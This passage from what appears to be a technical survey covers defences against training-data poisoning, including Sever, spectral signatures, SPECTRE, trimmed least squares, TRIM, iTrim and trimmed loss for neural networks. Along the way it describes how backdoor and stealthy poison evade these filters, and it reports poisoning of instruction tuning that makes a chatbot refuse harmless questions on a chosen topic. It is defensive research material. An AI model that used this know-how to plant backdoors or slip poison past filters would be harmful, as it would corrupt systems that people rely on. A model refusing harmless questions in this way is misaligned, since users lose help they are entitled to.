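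In ridge regression, the labels affect the fitted weights only through the sum of label times input. The attack added outliers that cancelled the clean data's sum, so every weight became zero and the model predicted zero for every input. The cancellation was spread over many outliers, so each one could look ordinary.

When the outliers amounted to 10% of the clean drug data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without an attack. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they mainly deleted good examples, which gave the outliers more influence.

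Sever had a clear advantage only above about 1.5% outliers on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data. The attack required roughly 2% and 5% outliers, respectively, to succeed, so there was little damage to prevent below those levels. With few outliers, every method had a lower error than the original drug data produced, apparently because it removed natural outliers.

### Spam experiments

For classification, Diakonikolas and colleagues trained SVMs on synthetic data and on 4,137 Enron emails with 5,116 features. They generated the poison with Koh and colleagues' algorithm, whose attacks had evaded the simpler filters on the Enron data.

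On the synthetic data, attacks with only 1.5% outliers could raise the loss-based filter's error above 30%, while Sever's error stayed close to the clean error of 5.8%. The attacks that worked best against Sever, using up to 3% outliers, raised its error to at most 9.05%.

On the emails, the researchers tried 96 settings of the attack. No single setting defeated all the simpler methods, but each of those methods did badly against at least one. With 1% outliers, the worst attack on each simpler method produced an error of 13.4% to 20.5%, compared with 7.3% for the worst attack on Sever and 3% without poison.

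With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Its error was at most 7% on 42 of 48 attacks, but on the other six, the first round missed some of the outliers. The first model classified these outliers correctly, so they had zero hinge loss and therefore a zero gradient. They stood out only after Sever had deleted the other outliers, when the retrained model misclassified them. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

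The defender had some help in these tests. The number of examples to delete depended on the true number of outliers, and the researchers tuned the regularisation on clean data. They searched for the attack settings that hurt Sever most, but for the SVMs they did not design a new attack around Sever's gradient test.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) later tested Sever on MNIST digits against "gradient canceling", which chooses poisoned points whose gradients offset those of the clean data at a bad model. Sever reduced the damage for every type of model tested. Keeping the poisoned pixels within the range of the clean ones made the attack harder to filter but also less harmful.

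### Spectral signatures of backdoors

Backdoors are harder for gradient filters to detect, because poisoned examples that the network has learned to fit probably have small gradients, like the hidden outliers in the spam data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tried several such methods, including Sever, and found that they did not reliably detect backdoor examples.

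Their own method keeps Sever's scoring rule but applies it to the network's internal representations, the numbers that a late layer computes for each input. After training, the defender centres the representations within each class and scores each example by its squared projection onto the class's top singular direction. The defender then deletes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added, and retrains. Because the trigger strongly predicts the label, training amplifies it in the representations, which separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. On raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

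The method works if the means of the two groups are far enough apart. A distance of σ√(6/η) is enough when both groups have variance at most σ² in every direction and the poison makes up a share η of the class. That is 11σ for a share of 5% and 24σ for 1%. Rarer poison adds less variance, so it has to lie further away to stand out.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 images with the wrong label and a small mark as the trigger. In their main results, the trigger then worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images. After filtering and retraining, its success rate was within one percentage point of the rate on a network trained on clean data. In the least successful case, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2% of the images with the trigger.

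*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) soon evaded the test with poisoned images whose representations were close to those of clean images. The defender knew which class to search. The class contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned.

The test also fails when clean images vary more in some other direction than the poison does. To correct for this, *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates the mean and covariance of the clean representations with a robust method, then rescales the data so that clean points vary equally in every direction. This makes the poison stand out. Its score also combines several directions, because an attacker can spread the signal by using different triggers for different groups of poisoned images. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on CIFAR-10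 after each defence.

| Trigger in training | Poisoned images | No defence | Top direction only | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| One of three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| One of three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the simpler filter made the backdoor more effective because it deleted clean images and kept the poison. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE detected the DOORPING attack on some data sets but could not separate the poison on CIFAR-10.

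Spectral tests remain in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models that process code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them in federated learning.

*GradSentry* (2026) uses gradients to find backdoor examples in the data for fine-tuning language models. It measures how evenly the singular values of each example's gradient matrix are spread, instead of looking for a direction that many examples share. Poisoned examples had a more even spread than clean ones across different attacks and poison ratios. The method needs a separate gradient for every example, which can take a lot of memory, and its experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning.

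### Iterative filtering in 2025 and 2026

Filters like Sever's also suit distributed training, where many machines send gradients to a server and some may send arbitrary values. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) builds on a filter that withstands a corrupted share below 1/12 but needs a bound on the clean variance, which the defender estimates from other clean samples. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses a "covariance-agnostic" filter that does not need this bound. This filter can reduce the error by a factor of up to √d compared with simpler ways of combining gradients.

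The error of order √η has been harder to improve. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) obtains the same order for a more difficult task, in which the model must also perform well on future data that differ from the training data. Diakonikolas and colleagues had hoped for an error closer to order η, but thought this was probably impossible without stronger assumptions. According to *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026), sum-of-squares methods achieve the optimal error for well-behaved data, but the number of samples they need grows as a higher power of d.

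Many of these guarantees also leave a substantial chance of failure. For data in which only a few features matter, *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) proves that its filter deletes at most three clean examples for each corrupted one. The proof guarantees this with probability at least 5/8 when at most 1/18 of the examples are corrupted.

Filtering can still help when most of the data is poison. In 2025 work on polynomial filters, Klivans and colleagues let an adversary add any number of examples but remove none. If the whole set is Q times as large as its clean part, their learner's error on clean data is at most about Q times the share of the whole set that the best rule gets wrong. If the adversary doubles the data set and the best rule gets 3% of the total wrong, the error on clean data is at most about 6%, and no learner can guarantee less than 3%. If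 the added examples instead contradict the clean ones so much that every rule gets half of the total wrong, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

This result requires a distribution known in advance and rules that polynomials can approximate closely from both above and below. Some classes don't qualify, such as monotone functions, where switching a feature from 0 to 1 never changes a positive label to a negative one. Klivans and colleagues prove that learning these functions from such heavily poisoned data takes a number of examples exponential in d.

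## TRIM and trimmed least squares for regression

In linear regression, Sever looks for examples that combine a large residual with an unusual input, while trimmed loss uses only the residual. Statisticians have used trimmed loss for regression since the 1980s, and in 2018 a method called TRIM applied it as a defence against data poisoning.

### Least trimmed squares

Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, noted that most attempts to make least squares robust had replaced the square but kept the sum. Huber regression, for example, squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. This protects the fit against extreme labels but not against extreme inputs, which have so much leverage that a single one can still move the line arbitrarily far. Rousseeuw instead replaced the sum, choosing the fit that minimises the median of the squared residuals.

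He tried the median method on 30 good points scattered closely around the line y = x + 2 and 20 bad points in a cluster around (7, 2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber regression gave almost the same line. The median method gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, and it still fit the good points when there were 26 of them and 24 bad ones.

The median of the squared residuals makes poor use of clean data, because halving the typical error of the estimate takes about eight times as many examples. Rousseeuw therefore also proposed least trimmed squares, for which four times as many are enough. It chooses the model θ that minimises

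r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎,

where r²₍₁₎ is the smallest squared residual under θ, r²₍₂₎ the next smallest, and so on. The number h is fixed in advance and is at least about half of the N examples. For any given model, the h examples with the smallest residuals are the cheapest ones to keep, so this is the same as choosing a model and a subset of h examples together to minimise the loss on the subset.

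We can see why trimmed least squares resists so much corruption by counting clean points. Suppose 24 of 50 points are bad and h is 26. The 26 clean points are one possible subset, so the smallest trimmed loss is no larger than the loss of a good line on those points. Any 26 points include at least two clean ones, and the chosen line must pass reasonably close to them to keep the loss that small. If no two clean points share the same input, this stops the line from moving arbitrarily far. With 25 bad points, a subset could contain only one clean point, and the adversary could place the bad ones on a steep line through it.

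For a model with d coefficients, including the intercept, the best choice of h gives a breakdown point of (⌊(N − d)/2⌋ + 1)/N, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is 25 out of 50 in the example and approaches one half as N grows. Rousseeuw proved that no method can do better if it has the property that adding a linear function to all the labels adds the same function to the fitted model.

A defender who expects less corruption can keep more of the data. Rousseeuw and van Driessen give the breakdown point as (N − h)/N, so keeping three quarters of the examples allows for about 25% corruption. Keeping fewer is safer but wasteful, because the method removes N − h examples even if they are not outliers, as *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) points out.

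### The search for the best subset

Unlike ordinary least squares, least trimmed squares has no formula for its solution (Zuo, 2022, *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*). Trying every subset is hopeless even with 100 examples, since there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to keep 80 of them.

*Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (Meng, Gómez and Mazumder, 2026) studies a version in which the learner may drop any number of examples, but each one dropped adds a fixed penalty μ to the loss. An example with residual r therefore contributes the smaller of r²/2 and μ. This caps what one bad example can add to the loss but makes the loss non-convex, and the problem is NP-hard.

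Finding the best subset is easier when the model has few coefficients. An example enters or leaves the best subset only when its residual crosses √(2μ) or −√(2μ). For a straight-line model, each of these thresholds corresponds to a line in the plane of possible slopes and intercepts. A thousand examples give 2,000 lines, which cut the plane into about two million regions. The best subset is the same throughout a region, so one least-squares fit per region is enough, instead of one for each of the 2^1000 subsets. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, and Meng and colleagues knew of no practical program of this kind for three or more.

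They built the same geometry into a branch-and-bound solver, which rules out whole groups of subsets by proving that none can beat the best solution found so far. Earlier exact solvers of this general type could handle roughly 100 examples and ten features. On synthetic data with 5,000 examples and 20 features, the new solver took a minute to find a solution provably within 1% of the optimum, while competing solvers failed to do so in an hour.

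Most software uses a shortcut instead. Rousseeuw and van Driessen's FAST-LTS takes a candidate model, keeps the h examples with the smallest residuals, refits the model to them, and repeats. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* describes FAST-LTS as applying this "concentration step" to many candidates, each obtained from a random subsample. On small data sets it typically finds the exact optimum, but this isn't guaranteed. Meng and colleagues warn that a solution short of the optimum need not have the robustness proved for least trimmed squares.

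### Trimming after dimension reduction

*Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) applies trimming to poisoned data with many features. It assumes that the clean inputs lie close to a subspace of only k dimensions. If n of the examples are clean, the method first finds the subspace that best fits some set of n examples, then runs a trimmed regression on the k coordinates within it.

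The adversary can attack either step. Without noise, the defender can recover the subspace exactly if the number of poisoned points plus the largest number of clean points that fit into fewer than k dimensions is less than n. Suppose 900 of 1,000 clean inputs fit into k − 1 dimensions. An adversary with 100 points can then create a false last dimension supported by as many points as the true one.

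Once the defender has the right subspace, the bound on the prediction error is proportional to the noise in the clean labels. If the clean labels follow a linear rule exactly, and any n examples include enough clean ones to determine that rule, the adversary cannot cause any prediction error.

Both steps require finding the best subset of n examples, which would take exponential time. For practical use, Liu and colleagues replaced the search with a loop that alternates between fitting and trimming. They had no guarantee that the loop would reach the optimum, but in their tests it typically came close from a random start.

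### The TRIM algorithm

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, used the same loop as a defence for linear regression in general and called it TRIM. The training set has n clean examples and αn poisoned ones, where α is the poison ratio and is below 1. TRIM looks for the model θ and the subset I of exactly n examples that minimise

L(I, θ) = (mean squared error of θ on I) + λΩ(θ).

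The last term is an optional penalty on large weights. Ridge regression penalises their squares, and LASSO penalises their absolute values, which sets many weights to zero. The defender has to supply the number of poisoned examples before running the algorithm, which has five steps.

1. Pick n of the (1 + α)n examples at random.
2. Fit a model to them by minimising L.
3. Compute the residual of every example in the training set, and make the n examples with the smallest squared residuals the new subset.
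4. Fit a new model to this subset and record its loss R.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until R is the same as in the previous round, then output the model.

Unlike Sever, which deletes examples permanently, TRIM can leave out an example in one round and include it in the next, because step 3 always covers the whole training set.

TRIM always stops, because neither step can increase the loss. Let I and θ be the subset and model after one round, with loss R = L(I, θ), and let I′, θ′ and R′ be their values after the next. Step 3 chooses the best subset for the old model, so L(I′, θ) ≤ L(I, θ). Step 4 chooses the best model for the new subset, so L(I′, θ′) ≤ L(I′, θ). Together these give R′ ≤ R. The recorded loss depends only on the subset, and there are finitely many subsets, so the loss cannot keep falling, and TRIM stops the first time it does not fall.

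This limits the number of rounds only to the number of subsets, which is extremely large. In the experiments, TRIM took at most a few dozen rounds.

### Five points and five starts

A small example shows how the loop can go wrong. The clean points are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), the poisoned point is (4, 0), and the model is y = wx, with slope w. Least squares sets w to the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². This gives 30/46, or 0.652, on all five points and 1 on the clean points alone.

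TRIM keeps four points, so it has five possible starting subsets, each of which leaves out one point.

| Left out at the start | First slope | Residual at (4, 4) | Residual at (4, 0) | Left out next | Final slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1 | 0 | −4 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.644 | 1.42 | −2.58 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.619 | 1.52 | −2.48 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 0.568 | 1.73 | −2.27 | (4, 0) | 1 |
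| (4, 4) | 0.467 | 2.13 | −1.87 | (4, 4) | 0.467 |

TRIM drops either the clean point (4, 4) or the poisoned point (4, 0), because at least one of them always has a larger residual than any of the other three points. The model predicts 4w at x = 4, so TRIM drops the poisoned point whenever w is above one half. The last start gives a slope just below one half, so TRIM drops the clean point again, fits the same four points and stops.

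In that case the defence makes the fit worse. Its mean squared error on the four clean points is 2.13, compared with 0.91 for ordinary least squares on all five.

Running TRIM from several random subsets and keeping the solution with the lowest trimmed loss would solve the problem here, because the bad solution has a trimmed loss of 1.87 and the good one, with a slope of 1, has a loss of zero. FAST-LTS does this, but TRIM as published starts from one random subset. One start in five fails in this example, so the chance that five independent starts all fail is 1 in 3,125. More starts help less when the adversary has arranged the poison so that a bad model has the lowest trimmed loss.

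### A guarantee for the best solution

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound on the damage that holds however the clean data are distributed and wherever the adversary puts its points. The bound applies to the model θ̂ and subset Î that together have the lowest possible trimmed loss. Let θ* be the model the learner would have fitted to the n clean examples.

- The clean examples are themselves a permitted subset, because there are exactly n of them. The loss of θ̂ on Î is therefore at most the loss of θ* on the clean data.
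- At most αn of the examples in Î are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. Take any (1 − α)n of these clean ones and call them D′.
- Squared errors are never negative, so the total squared error of θ̂ on D′ is at most its total on Î, which is at most n times the loss on Î.
- Dividing by the (1 − α)n examples in D′ gives

(mean squared error of θ̂ on D′) ≤ (loss of θ* on the clean data) / (1 − α).

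If the poisoned points make up 20% of the whole training set, α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. The factor rises to 2 when α is 0.5 and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

TRIM may not find θ̂, and the theorem does not cover any other solution. In the five-point example, the clean loss is zero, so θ̂ must fit at least three clean points exactly. The solution with slope 0.467 fits none of them exactly.

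The theorem also covers only (1 − α)n of the clean examples and puts no limit on the error for the other αn. Suppose a model of the form y = wx adjusts the dose of a medicine, where x is 1 for patients who also take a second drug and 0 otherwise. Of 1,000 clean records, 800 have x = 0 and y = 0. The other 200 have x = 1, half with a label of 0.9 and half with 1.1. The clean model has a slope of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.002. The adversary adds 250 records with x = 1 and y = 0. A slope of zero now fits 1,050 records perfectly, so the lowest trimmed loss is zero, and the best solution leaves out every clean record of a patient who takes the second drug.

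The theorem holds because the model has no error on 750 of the 800 ordinary patients. But its mean squared error on all the clean records is 0.202, about a hundred times that of the clean model. Jagielski and colleagues argue that when α is small, the error on D′ should be close to the error on all the clean data. That is reasonable if the missing examples are typical, but here the adversary chooses them. The adversary only needs to outnumber the clean examples of one uncommon type, as it did with the single-word messages in the spam example.

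### Tests on medical, loan and house data

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three regression tasks: predicting a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin, the interest rate on a loan, and the price of a house. The data sets had 167, 89 and 275 features respectively after conversion to numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers used 1,400 records from each set, a third of them for training, and averaged the results over five runs.

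They also designed the attacks. The strongest attack starts with copies of real records whose labels have been moved to the far end of the permitted range, then adjusts inputs and labels step by step to raise the trained model's error. The poison made up 4% to 20% of the training set. Without a defence, the attack multiplied the mean squared error by up to 155.7. With 20% poison, a LASSO model's warfarin dose changed by 139% for the median patient.

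With TRIM, the errors of ridge regression and LASSO were at most 1% higher than those of models trained on clean data, on all three tasks and at every level of poisoning. On the house data, LASSO with TRIM had an error 6.42% lower than the clean model's, perhaps because TRIM had also dropped some unusual houses.

The other defences did much worse than TRIM. On the house data, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and looks for the widest agreement, brought this down to 4.66 times the clean error. Compared with no defence, Reject On Negative Impact, the spam filter study's test of how each example affects accuracy, raised the error by 18%, and Huber regression more than tripled it. Across all the tests, TRIM's error was lower than RANSAC's by a factor of up to 75, Reject On Negative Impact's by up to 71 and Huber regression's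 by up to 1,295. TRIM was also the fastest, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC, 7.86 for Huber regression and 15.69 for Reject On Negative Impact.

These failures fit the methods' known weaknesses. RANSAC does poorly with many features, and Reject On Negative Impact does poorly when no single example does much damage. Huber regression does not protect against extreme inputs, and Jagielski and colleagues had noticed that the most effective poison lies near the corners of the permitted range.

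The researchers helped RANSAC and Huber regression by choosing the best of five settings for each, but TRIM had a bigger advantage because it was given the exact number of poisoned examples. The attacker designed its poison for a learner that trains on all the data and did not try to evade TRIM. Poison that moves an ordinary model as far as possible tends to lie far from the true line, where trimming can find it.

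### Misjudging the poisoned share

In practice, a defender does not know how many examples are poisoned, and underestimating the number has different consequences from overestimating it. With 1,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones, a defender who expects only 200 poisoned examples keeps 1,050, and every subset of that size contains at least 50 poisoned examples. The 1,000 clean examples are no longer a permitted subset, so the proof fails at its first step. Only the permitted range of inputs and labels then limits the damage.

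The proof still works if the defender overestimates the number of poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues make this point about their own method, which needs only a lower bound on the number of clean examples, because having more clean examples is equivalent to the adversary not using its whole budget. But the guarantee gets weaker. If the defender keeps 750 examples, at least 500 of them are clean, and the same counting gives a factor of 750/500, or 1.5, on those 500. With the correct number, the factor was 1.33 on 750 clean examples.

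Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured the effect of both mistakes. They poisoned the same three data sets at a ratio of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest at the correct guess and rose on either side of it. When the guess was too high, TRIM removed good examples, and with them some of the structure that the model needed to learn.

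Their attack was simpler than Jagielski and colleagues'. It copies records whose labels lie near one end of the permitted range and moves the copies' labels to the other end, without knowledge of the model. A poison ratio of 4% doubled the mean squared error of most of the models they tried, averaged over 26 data sets. On the warfarin data, which 59 contributors had compiled, a ratio of 2%, roughly one contributor's share, was enough to cut the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by about a fifth. Huber regression was almost unaffected by this attack, although it had failed in the earlier tests. The poisoned records had ordinary inputs and extreme labels, which is the case Huber's method was designed for.

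The usual way to choose such a setting is to try several values and compare them on held-out data. Müller and colleagues rule this out because the held-out data would contain poison too. With mean squared error, unlike the count of mistakes in Kearns and Li's test, a few extreme examples can determine which setting looks best.

Müller and colleagues' method, iTrim, uses the training loss instead. It runs TRIM with evenly spaced guesses at the fraction of poisoned data, starting from zero, and records the loss on the remaining examples. While poison remains, each increase in the guess removes some very badly fitted examples and the loss drops steeply. Once the poison is gone, further trimming removes only ordinary examples and the loss hardly changes. On the warfarin data with 4% poison, the loss fell by several orders of magnitude up to a guess of 4% and then levelled off. iTrim picks the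 first guess at which the loss differs from the previous loss by less than a threshold. With labels scaled to lie between 0 and 1, thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well.

In the tests on 26 data sets, the defender assumed a ratio of at most 14%, while the true ratio ranged from 0% to 10%. iTrim consistently outperformed TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%, especially when there was little poison. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, the mean absolute error of the median model was 8.49 without poison, 11.07 with it, and 8.51 after iTrim. A run took 1.6 minutes on average.

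The loss curve bends only if the model fits the poisoned examples much worse than the clean ones. An adversary can avoid this by accepting less damage per example, and the defender then can't use high losses to find the poisoned examples or the bend to count them.

### Poison that the model fits well

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied attackers who want both to do damage and to go unnoticed. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence is in use. They varied how much weight the attacker gives each aim, and tested TRIM, Huber regression and Sever on four data sets, including the loan data.

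When the attacker cared only about damage, TRIM and Sever generally worked well at low levels of poison and worse at high ones. Most of the defences left the model with a higher error than no defence when the attacker cared mostly about stealth. Stealthy attacks do less damage per poisoned example, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider this realistic when the data come from sensors, because a flaw in one device often exists in thousands of identical ones.

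Natural noise in the clean labels can cause TRIM to miss poisoned ones. Suppose the model estimates a single mean, and 1,000 clean labels follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An adversary adds 250 labels, all equal to 1, which moves the ordinary mean to 0.2. TRIM is given the number of poisoned labels and drops the 250 labels furthest from its current estimate. But almost a third of the clean labels are more than 1 away from the centre, so every label it drops is clean. Most of these are on the negative side, so dropping them pushes the estimate up until it settles at about 0.44. With TRIM, the poison adds about 0.19 to the mean squared error on clean data, compared with 0.04 with no defence.

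TRIM can fail when there is a lot of poison, even if the poison is not well hidden. In a synthetic example, it began to miss poisoned points once they made up more than about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that this much poison pulls the model towards the poisoned points until the clean points have the larger errors. The same thing happened with the unlucky start in the five-point example. The breakdown point of almost one half does not rule this out, because it applies to the exact solution and guarantees only that the estimate stays bounded.

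Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible labels for each input, and rejects examples whose labels fall outside it. It does not rank the examples or remove a fixed number of them. Poison that conflicts with the clean data widens the range, so the filter becomes less likely to delete good examples as the poison increases. In the synthetic example it still worked with 30% poison. On the real data it was competitive with the other defences when there was little poison, and better than most of them above roughly 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks.

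## Trimming high-loss examples in neural networks

TRIM works when the model is too simple to fit both the clean data and the poison. A large neural network can fit both because it has enough parameters to memorise individual wrong labels, and after that no example has a high loss. Shen and Sanghavi (2018) avoided this problem in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* by measuring the loss early in training, before the network has memorised much. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still lists their method among the defences that act during training.

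### Networks learn clean examples first

Shen and Sanghavi trained networks on four kinds of bad data and, after each pass through the training set, checked which examples the network got right. Two data sets were CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% wrong labels, random in one and systematic in the other. A third contained 250 backdoor images. The fourth was an unlabelled mixture of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, used to train a network that generates images. In all four cases, the network was more accurate on the clean examples than on the bad ones early in training.

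They did not explain why this happens or when it would not. A plausible explanation is that correctly labelled pictures of cats have a lot in common, so learning from one also lowers the loss on the others. A cat with a random wrong label conflicts with the other cats, so the network can fit it only by memorising that picture. If this is right, the gap should disappear when the poisoned examples fit a pattern the network has already learned.

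### The loop

The method alternates between selecting examples and training on them, as TRIM does.

1. Train a network on all the examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example and select a fixed share with the lowest loss.
3. Reset the network to random weights and train it on the selected examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

Resetting the weights makes the network less likely to get stuck in a bad solution from an earlier round. Shen and Sanghavi also preferred a full training run in each round to a single gradient step, because bad examples can skew one step more easily than a whole run.

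On CIFAR-10, they stopped training early in the first four rounds so that the losses in step 2 came from networks that had not yet memorised the bad examples. In later rounds, they trained to the end. As with TRIM, the defender must decide in advance how many examples to keep.

### The guarantee for linear models

Shen and Sanghavi proved that the loop works for linear regression when the adversary can change labels but not inputs. The clean labels follow a linear rule with parameters θ*, plus random noise of size σ, while the corrupted labels can take any value. The theorem needs on the order of d log d examples, with inputs spread out well enough that every large subset determines all the parameters. The share of clean examples must exceed a certain threshold, and the defender must keep a smaller share than that of the clean examples. With high probability, the model θ_t after t rounds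 then satisfies

‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖ ≤ ½‖θ_t − θ*‖ + cσ,

where c is a constant. (The full bound has one more term, which shrinks as the data set grows.)

Suppose the first model is 10 units from θ* and cσ is 0.1. The bound falls to 5.1 after one round and 2.65 after two, and approaches 0.2 from above.

The proof pairs each corrupted example in the kept set with a clean example outside it. Such a pairing always exists because the defender keeps fewer examples than there are clean ones, so every corrupted example that gets in leaves at least one clean example out. The corrupted example must have the smaller residual. The clean example's residual consists only of the model's current error and the noise, so the corrupted example's effect on the next model is limited to about that size. As the model improves, the part of this effect due to its current error shrinks, but the part due to noise remains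 because a false label within σ of the true rule looks like a clean one.

More data does not remove this remaining error. In the earlier example of false labels hidden within the spread of the clean ones, TRIM would produce the same wrong estimate with ten times as many labels of each kind. In Shen and Sanghavi's simulations with 100 features, extra data also did not reduce the error when the noise was large.

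The threshold on the clean share is also fairly high. Even with ideally spread inputs, the formula in the proof guarantees a halving of the error only if corrupted examples make up less than about 18% of the kept set. If all the corrupted examples could end up in that set, the clean share would have to be above roughly 85%.

Convergence is faster when the wrong labels are random, since fewer of them fit the model as it improves. Convergence is less certain when the wrong labels follow their own linear rule. Shen and Sanghavi's theorem for that case requires the initial model to be closer to the true rule than to the false one, and sometimes much closer.

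### Results with wrong labels

The experiments went well beyond what the theorem covers, using neural networks and up to 80% wrong labels. Random errors replaced a label with any of the wrong ones, while systematic errors gave all the mislabelled examples of a class the same wrong label. The defender kept a share of the examples five percentage points below the true clean share. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 16-layer network, and its last column is for a network trained only on the clean examples.

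| Type of error | Clean share | No defence | Trimming | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 60% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| Systematic | 80% | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Random | 30% | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| Random | 50% | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| Random | 70% | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Random | 90% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

On a small sample of MNIST digits with 40% systematic errors, repeating the loop raised accuracy from 74.3% after one round of trimming to 85.0% after five, compared with 66.7% without a defence. Deleting the points furthest from the centre of their class, much as the sphere rule does, gave only 70.3%.

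In 2018, the method was competitive with alternatives that needed verified examples. It reached 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors. MentorNet, which trains a second network to choose examples, reached 77.6% without verified examples and 88.7% with 5,000 of them, although it started from a classifier that was more accurate on clean data.

Trimming too much lowered accuracy when few examples were corrupted. On the MNIST sample with 10% systematic errors, keeping 85% of the examples raised accuracy from 92.4% with no defence to 92.7%, but keeping 75% lowered it to 90.6%.

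### Backdoors and early stopping

Shen and Sanghavi tested backdoors using the method of Tran and colleagues, with marked and mislabelled images making up 5% of one class. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 96.3% to 98.1% of marked test images in the four cases they reported. After four rounds of trimming with early stopping and one full round, it worked on 0.1% to 1.3%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 90%.

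The defender kept 98% of the training set in these tests and discarded about 1,000 images, roughly four times the number of poisoned ones. CIFAR-10 has many similar images of each class, so removing 750 or more clean ones did no visible harm.

Without early stopping, the defence performed poorly. A marked bird labelled "horse" has a high loss only while the network still classifies it by shape, before it has learned to associate the mark with "horse".

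The attackers in these tests did not try to evade the defence. They gave images the wrong labels, which produce a high loss until the network learns the trigger. Clean-label poison is correctly labelled, so its loss may be ordinary from the start.

### Poison that is easy to fit

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) studied poisoned data in instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of tasks and their answers. The poisoned examples tended to have a high loss because they either had wrong labels or were ones that a similar model fitted badly. Dropping the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss removed half of the poison, about eight times as much as deleting the same number of examples at random would have. After retraining, the attack still caused misclassifications 35.2% of the time, and validation accuracy fell by 3.0%.

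Here too, trimming had to happen after the loss on clean examples had fallen but before the loss on poisoned examples had also fallen. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure how well the attack works, so the right time to trim is hard to identify.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tried the same filter on poison that did not conflict with what the model had learned. Their poisoned examples, 1% of a training set of 10,000, taught a chatbot to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group of people. Dropping the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, whereas dropping a random half would have removed about 50%. This left around 52 poisoned examples among 5,000, a slightly higher share than before.

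Al Mamun and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had already taught the model to refuse requests, and that the poison only extended these refusals to new topics, which was easier to learn than writing a good answer.

### Flipped preferences

Preference training offers attackers another opportunity, because swapping two answers is enough to poison an example. The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, and annotators mark the response they prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these pairs to adjust a language model directly. It compares the model with a fixed reference copy, and the loss on one pair is

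−log S(β[log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]),

where y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the other one. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model and the reference copy give to a response, β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to the reference, and S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Before training, the model and the reference assign the same probabilities, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved the probability of the other. S is then 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. If an attacker has flipped the label of this pair, S is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. Trimmed loss would therefore exclude flipped pairs as long as the model has learned the true preferences.

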